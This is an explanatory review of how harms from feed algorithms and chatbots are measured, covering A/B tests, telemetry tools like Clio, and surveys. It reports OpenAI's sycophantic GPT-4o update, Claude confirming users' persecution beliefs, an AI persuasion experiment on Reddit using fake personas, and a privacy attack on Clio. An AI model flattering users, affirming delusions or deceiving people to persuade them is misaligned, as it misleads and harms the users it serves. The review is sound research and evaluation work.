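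Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. When Milli and colleagues asked users which posts they wanted to see, users preferred the algorithm's choices only slightly overall (by 0.06 SD). For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18 SD). Judging the algorithm by time spent would have hidden these preferences.

The researchers also simulated a feed of the posts each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may enjoy seeing their opponents insulted, but the simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so it couldn't include many civil alternatives.

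Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). The extension intercepted posts and sent them to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. A post with at least four of the features counted as polarising. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a random group. In another, with 529 people, it inserted extra ones. Both experiments lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and left feeds unchanged for the first three.

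Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing 91% fewer polarising posts made people 2.11 points warmer than the comparison group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing 23% more made them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers say these changes are about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but they measured feelings the day after the study and can't say whether the changes lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

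Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could easily differ more than the estimates do. But the two experiments randomised different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one result alone. 74.2% of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so few can have been trying to confirm a theory.

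Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X, and suggest that a platform could reduce polarising posts with little loss of engagement. Their sample was too small to reassure a company. By the formula above, an experiment on 727 people would usually detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more, before any adjustment for earlier behaviour, and a business that depends on advertising would care about much smaller differences.

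### Switching the algorithm on

Most feed experiments take something away from people who already have it. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been on the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

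Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithm were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this, because that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

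The researchers think this happened because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts from conservative political activists, and people who were new to it started following some of them. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed still follows those accounts and sees their posts. The evidence for each step is fairly good, but people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had opted out of the algorithm may also react to it differently. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but an unrecorded trait, such as a wish to be in control, could still explain it.

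If the explanation is right, experiments that switch an algorithm off will underestimate its effects. The Meta users whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed had already used the algorithmic feed for years, and they kept their lists of friends and pages.

Neither direction changed affective polarisation, although Piccardi and colleagues' extension did. The two results are compatible because the extension targeted the posts most likely to make people hostile, while X's algorithm changes many things at once. It promotes entertainment as well as politics and cuts posts from news organisations by 58%.

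Because Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X, they had to rely on most participants' self-reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed (85% said they had, at least most of the time), and X could have changed its algorithm at any point without the researchers knowing. The preferences of X's owner may also affect what the algorithm promotes, so the conservative shift in 2023 may not apply to other years or platforms.

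### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Chatbot developers also run A/B tests but publish few of the results. One exception is OpenAI's account, published on 2 May 2025, of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update in April and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

Developers train chatbots partly with reward signals, scores that determine which kinds of answer the model learns to give more often. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because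 people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version. Offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on prepared prompts without real users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation before deployment that measured sycophancy. It released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite some testers' unease.

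The release was complete by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

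Satisfaction was a poor outcome for detecting sycophancy in the A/B tests because flattered users are often satisfied. The randomisation may have been sound, and the tests may have measured accurately whether people liked the new version, which they did. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. A better test would have measured sycophancy directly, or asked people a week later how they felt about the advice they had followed.

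Asking users what they want, as Milli and colleagues did, may reveal problems that measuring time spent would miss. But a thumbs-up also expresses what a user wants, and here it was part of the problem. The two cases suggest that people's judgements are more useful when they can see what is wrong. A reader can recognise an angry post, but someone who asks for an opinion of her business plan may not know that the praise is undeserved.

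The episode is the closest public example of a product getting worse while its measured results improve, but it is incomplete as evidence of harm. OpenAI did not publish the size or results of its A/B tests, and it said its judgement about the role of user ratings was preliminary. Nobody measured whether people who used the update for those few days were worse off than those who didn't. The three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot did make such a comparison, but with recruited participants and set topics.

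A company could combine the two approaches by keeping a random group of ordinary users on the old version for several months and surveying both groups. Outsiders would find this harder. They could in principle use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, but rewriting someone's personal advice is more intrusive than reordering posts, and many people use chatbots through phone apps that an extension can't reach.

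### When one person's treatment affects another

Even a perfect A/B test that measures the right outcomes can miss effects that depend on how people respond to one another. Suppose Anna writes angry posts about politics because they get the most replies, and a platform gives 1% of its users a calmer feed. Anna loses about 1% of her audience, doesn't notice, and keeps writing as before. The experiment can show how a calmer selection of existing posts affects the people who see it. But if everyone had the calmer feed, Anna's angry posts would get far fewer replies, and she might start writing different ones. If many people did the same, public debate could change a good deal, and the experiment would not detect it.

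Milli and colleagues make this point about both their own audit and the Meta experiment. Twitter's algorithm may already have led people to write angrier posts, which also appear in the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds would then underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment changes another's outcome. It can also shrink the measured difference between groups. If Ben has the calmer feed and reposts fewer insults, his friend Carla sees fewer of them too, even though she is in the comparison group, and her hostility falls along with his. With chatbots, a woman who gives up AI and phones her brother for advice may relieve his loneliness as well as her own. If he is in the comparison group, his improvement will reduce the measured benefit of giving up AI.

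Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole groups, such as towns, schools or clusters of accounts that interact mostly with one another. If everyone in Anna's town gets the calmer feed, her local audience changes and her posts might too. This only partly works because people also have friends and readers elsewhere, and a national politician still writes for the whole country.

Randomising groups instead of individuals also makes an experiment less precise. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so surveying another resident adds less information than surveying an unrelated person. The effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. If a study has 20,000 people in 200 towns of 100 and ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the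 study is about as informative as one with 3,400 people randomised individually. The smallest difference it would usually detect rises from 0.04 SD to about 0.10 SD, so it would probably miss an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.

Some effects can be measured adequately only across a whole country or market. The deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues measured what happens when one person leaves Facebook while her friends remain. She may miss their news and invitations. If they all left together, they might make plans another way, and the benefit could be larger or smaller than the 0.060 SD the experiment found.

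### Experiments on people who did not agree

Users rarely know that they are in an A/B test, and companies generally treat acceptance of the terms of service as permission. Few people object when the test concerns the colour of a button. In 2014, Facebook's data scientist Adam Kramer and two academics published an experiment on users' emotions. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users. The experiment included 689,003 people, counting the comparison groups. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations.

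The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. After a public outcry, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, issued a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. Facebook might well have made a similar change to its feed as an ordinary product decision, without review or publication. Some defenders of the study worried that the outcry would lead companies to keep their results private.

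The Meta studies show that asking for consent affects the evidence by limiting who takes part. Fewer than one in a hundred of those invited may join, whereas a covert experiment can include everyone. But researchers can get consent without revealing everything. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues agreed to install software that could change their feeds, and most still didn't notice what it did. Jeffrey Hancock co-wrote both that study and the 2014 emotion study.

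In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers did not get users' consent. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

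Forum users publicly mark comments that change their minds, and the researchers used these marks to measure persuasion. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned these marks three to six times as often as human ones. This is weaker evidence of AI's persuasive power than it sounds, because the comparison was with whatever forum members happened to write, and a false claim of personal experience can persuade people whether a human or a machine makes it.

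The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to comply with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers argued that telling people would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. After moderators and users protested and Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

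The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone there. OpenAI had AI models write replies to existing posts and asked human evaluators to judge them, but never posted the replies on Reddit. This method measures how persuasive evaluators find an argument, but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

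## Usage telemetry from deployed systems

Usage telemetry is the record of how people use a deployed system. The operator analyses these records in aggregate, without changing anything users see. They cover what people chose to do, including things nobody would have thought to put in an experiment, and there are enough of them to count rare events.

Chatbot conversations are hard to review because people discuss private matters in them, such as their illnesses, their debts and their employers' plans, and send far more messages in a day than any team could read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic had its own model, Claude, read the conversations instead. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, but most researchers still call it Clio.

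### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Suppose a man asks Claude to help him write to his landlord about damp in the bedroom. Clio first extracts "facets" of the conversation, such as its language, length and task. The model that describes the task is told to leave out anything private, so it might write "draft a complaint to a landlord about housing conditions".

Clio then converts that phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together. It groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that starts by picking a set number of centres. The method assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The man's request ends up in a cluster with other tenants' complaints, even if they used different words.

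Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the extracted phrases and writes a title and a short summary. Another model checks the summary for private information, and Clio drops the cluster if that model finds any. Clio then arranges the thousands of clusters left under broader topics. An analyst can see how common conversations about complaints to landlords are and how long they run, but can't open the man's conversation.

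Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, at least when a model wrote them. A topic, such as a letter to a landlord, is much easier to identify from a transcript than a user's mental state, such as losing touch with reality.

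Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation would. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Analysts see only aggregates when they use Clio for research, but for this kind of investigation Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

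### Privacy protection without a guarantee

When used for research, Clio protects privacy through instructions to leave out private details, a minimum cluster size and a final check. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the resulting clusters. The audit does not guarantee privacy, and they acknowledge that a formal guarantee would be difficult to give for a system that produces free text.

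The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the analyst chooses. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, including the man's conversation could make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the published results therefore learns almost nothing about whether he was in the data, however clever they are and whatever else they know about him. To achieve this, analysts add random noise to the counts. The noise hardly matters in a cluster of 100,000 conversations but can swamp a cluster of ten, so the guarantee makes rare harms harder to find.

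Google researchers built Urania, which clusters conversations with a differentially private method and describes each cluster using keywords common enough to remain detectable after noise is added. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared the system with a non-private pipeline modelled on Clio. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators in the original tests preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several private methods, calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to make.

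The lack of a guarantee matters if somebody attacks the system. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) ran a local copy of Clio on a mixture of real public chats and artificial medical ones. They planted conversations of their own and, knowing only the supposed patient's age, gender and one symptom, extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. Clio's final privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the dataset was large.

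Anthropic had meanwhile commissioned an outside audit, and its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's sampling period or research question, and most planted conversations would never be selected. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Both sides accept that a leak is possible but disagree about how much work it would take. One of the three critics, Peter Kairouz, also helped to build Urania.

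### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations that might leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. It considered three ways this could happen. A chatbot can distort a user's picture of reality, for instance by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It can make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or it can take over actions that ought to express her values, such as writing every message she sends her partner.

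The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.

It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In one cluster of such cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Severe potential for action distortion was rarer, at about 1 in 6,000 by Anthropic's count. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development,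 which made up about 40% of all conversations.

"Potential" is an important qualification. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls access to medicines and largely determines what the patient believes about his own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, a woman who sends a message exactly as Claude wrote it may have found the words she wanted. Researchers usually can't tell from the transcript whether she did, because it doesn't contain her values.

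The researchers also looked in the conversations for signs of actual disempowerment, such as users who had acted on a false belief or came back to say that a message Claude drafted "wasn't me". They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them.

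Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. That is reasonable, but the figures depend on how a model interpreted what users wrote about themselves, and nobody checked whether the events took place. The transcripts also do not show whether a user would have ended the relationship anyway.

### More cases over time, and better ratings

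Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time by sampling more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise came shortly after the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months instead of appearing all at once. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or the only change may have been in who gave ratings. As models improve, fewer people have a reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The sample isn't enough to tell these explanations apart,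 and it doesn't show that disempowerment rose among Claude's users as a whole.

In the same data, the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. People apparently disliked the outcome when they could see it, much as readers of angry posts could say they didn't want them.

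These ratings fit the hypothesis that a developer could harm users by tuning a product on their approval. They are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Also, people who trust Claude may both confide in it and rate it generously.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which scores possible answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to tempt a model into disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore pushed Claude neither towards disempowerment, as raw ratings might have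 done, nor away from it.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI's project with the MIT Media Lab combined a study of platform data with the four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. For the platform study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They followed "power users", who had been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of the feature at least once, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

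Language models searched the transcripts for affective cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. To reduce computation, five broad classifiers (for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence) ran on each conversation first, and twenty narrower ones ran only if a related broad classifier had detected a cue. Researchers saw the resulting labels but not the conversations. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, they linked each person's conversations, so they could follow individuals for up to three months.

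Power users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue. But even among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people showed some cues in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these people almost completely. The researchers chose the group for heavy voice use, so the result can't show what share of all emotional conversations on ChatGPT comes from a small minority.

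Over time, most power users' cues stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. People entered the power-user group on a day when they were using the voice mode unusually heavily, so they were likely to be closer to normal later, which makes the decline less reassuring.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed users through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. About 400 respondents could be matched to enough English conversations for comparison, and those who considered it a friend had more affective cues in their transcripts. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But people chose whether to answer, and a survey on the website would have missed many users of the voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

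In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The clear difference disappeared when the randomised trial assigned people to voice or text. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, and OpenAI could easily have concluded from telemetry alone that voice caused the difference.

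### Weekly rates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The psychosis figure that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from this release.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if 800 million are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
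| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The choice of denominator changes these figures several-fold. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania can't be compared directly with the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion, because OpenAI counted users over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. If every conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of being a severe case, about 0.76% of people who held ten conversations in a week would have at least one. The cases are probably concentrated in fewer people, which would make the true share lower, but nobody can calculate it from the published rate.

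The two companies also measured different things. OpenAI counted signs of illness in the user, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude made matters worse or might have. Better replies from a model could reduce the second count but might hardly change the first, or might even raise it if people in crisis found the chatbot more helpful and used it more.

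OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change its numbers because the conversations are so rare.

### When most flags are wrong

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations it leaves alone. Suppose a harm appears in 0.1% of conversations and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

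Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are true cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. That makes 1,089 flags, so the apparent rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are true cases.

Researchers who know the classifier's accuracy can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

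Here the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. If the researchers believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, they would estimate a rate of 0.21%, more than twice the true one. If they believed it was 98.9%, they would get a negative number.

Trends are also hard to measure. If the harm doubled to 0.2% of conversations, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which a company might dismiss as noise. A small change in how people write or in the classifier could cause the same rise without any change in harm.

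Measuring a rate as low as 0.076% requires an extremely specific classifier. Sharma and colleagues' classifier must have been more than 99.9% specific, because at 99.9% false alarms alone would have produced a higher rate than they observed. At 99.95% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the corrected rate of severe reality distortion would be about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,500. With the same sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, it would be 0.073%, close to the published figure. Screening out irrelevant conversations first probably helped reduce false alarms, although the screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

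The published checks aren't enough to determine which of these values is right. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. By the rule of three, showing that no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations sets off a false alarm would require about 30,000 harmless conversations without any false alarms. People would have to read all of them to confirm that they were harmless, which Clio was designed to avoid.

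The classifier for users who treat Claude as a superior being wrongly flagged some users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master", and some conversations with the words "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement. The estimate of 1 in 1,300 is best read as evidence that the conversations it covers are rare but number in the thousands each day on a large service.

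### What the records leave out

Telemetry doesn't record what users do after they close the window. If a woman asks Claude whether to stop taking her medication, the log contains her question and the answer but not what she did next. A man who stops seeing his friends may never mention them to ChatGPT. If he then moves to a companion app, OpenAI sees fewer emotional conversations from him, which might look like an improvement.

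Usage data also leaves out people who quit, which affects the weekly rates. Suppose 1,000 users start to show signs of a crisis each week. If each keeps using the product for four weeks, about 4,000 will appear in any week's count. If they all leave after one week, the count falls to 1,000, though just as many people are having crises. A product can therefore look safer than another because the users it harms leave sooner.

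These studies omit some users and lack information about others. The Claude samples exclude business customers. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations and knew little about the people in them, including their gender. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, partly for privacy, so they could not see whether someone who believed a false story later stopped believing it.

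Telemetry's most serious limitation is that it has no comparison group. It can't show how many of the users with signs of suicidal planning would have had them even if they hadn't used ChatGPT, or how many people decided against suicide because of ChatGPT.

### The operator chooses the definitions

Almost everyone who has published rates like these works for the company concerned or with its permission. The company decides what counts as harm, how severe a case must be, which weeks to sample and whether to publish. The severity threshold greatly affects the rate, so a company could truthfully advertise very different numbers from the same paper. Sharma and colleagues' headline rate for severe action distortion was about 1 in 6,000, but they clustered 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 1 in 114 of the sample. "Moderate" here means that the user regularly hands over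 significant decisions, which many people would consider worth reporting.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. Anthropic also concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and in 2026 it let three outside groups use its data to investigate questions of their own. Companies do publish some unflattering results, such as OpenAI's finding about dependence among heavy users and Anthropic's about disempowerment. But outsiders can't tell how many analyses a company ran and didn't publish.

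The bias can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem in every one, however trivial. The company recommends always allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. Clio's standard instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, which sometimes produces summaries based on the worst interpretation of a conversation. These mistakes are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the conversations behind a summary.

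Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own product, and outsiders can try them on public collections of chats. Shared definitions would make it harder for a company to look better in a comparison by choosing a convenient definition, though each company would still be assessing its own product.

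### Putting usage data into tests before release

Telemetry detects harm after it has reached somebody, but developers can use the findings to test the next model. When OpenAI published its weekly distress rates, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Anthropic has used clusters from Clio as starting points for simulated conversations and test tasks. According to *Clio*, an entry in an unofficial index to the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one assessment of that model's preferences. Tests based on usage data are more likely to resemble what users ask for than tests researchers invent.

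Tests that try each request only a few times may miss behaviour that appears once in thousands of replies. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

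Nobody can try every question 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They steer the model to make a version that misbehaves much more often, in the way that Kirk and colleagues steered theirs to seek a relationship. They collect answers from this unsafe version and then weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. For *k* answers, the estimate is

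(1/*k*) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's.

In a simplified example, the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which matter more in everyday use than requests for help with a crime.

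The estimate depends on how accurately a program identifies harmful answers. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples, but the same kind of automated judge marked both, so agreement doesn't show that the judge was right. If only 1 in 10,000 answers is truly harmful, even a few false alarms would dominate the result, as they do in telemetry. The unsafe version must also misbehave in the same ways as the original, or the method will need many more answers to find the harmful ones it is missing.

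Slightly rephrasing a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore needs to know how people phrase their questions and how often they ask them, and telemetry can supply both. If users ask a certain kind of question two million times a day, and the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the developer should expect about 200 harmful answers a day. The developer could make this estimate before releasing the model, but it would not show what people did after receiving those answers.

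## Surveys, donated conversations, clinical records and incident reports

A company's usage records cover only what happens while someone is using the product, and outside researchers rarely see them. Those researchers can instead survey people about their wellbeing, ask them to donate their conversations, and read accounts by doctors, relatives, journalists and lawyers. These sources can describe events that usage records can't, such as a hospital admission or a lost job. But none of them involves random assignment, and several cover only people who have already been harmed.

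### Depression among daily users

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed an internet survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

About one in ten (10.3%) used AI at least daily, and 87.1% of those used it for personal purposes. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and similar characteristics, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), or about 0.16 SD. Daily users also had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

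Depression could lead to AI use rather than result from it. Someone who sleeps badly and has stopped answering her friends has more reason than most to talk to a chatbot at night. In the survey, 12.5% of people with at least moderate symptoms used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of everyone else. The odds ratio from these raw counts is about 1.35, whether we compare the odds of depression between daily users and others or the odds of daily use between depressed people and others, so a single survey gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

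Something else, such as losing a job, could also cause both, and the researchers had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit all three explanations equally well.

Some details make it less likely that AI use simply causes harm. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, no worse than those who used it once a day. According to the paper's summary, the link was strongest among younger users, but the results show higher odds at ages 45 to 64 (54%) than at 25 to 44 (32%), and no significant link at 18 to 24. The participants had volunteered for an online panel, so they may not be typical of American adults even after weighting to match the census.

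*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI overall. Using AI for companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms, and using it to search for information with fewer. But using it for writing assistance or programming was associated with a larger increase in symptoms than companionship was. Students with heavy workloads may use more AI and feel worse, and similar confounding could explain the companionship result.

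### Character.AI users and their chats

Researchers learn more from surveys when participants also share their conversations. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including fictional heroes and romantic partners. Of these participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

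Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. A survey with one multiple-choice question would have missed most of this. The classification may overcount companionship, though, because a romantic scene in a shared story can look like companionship without being meant that way.

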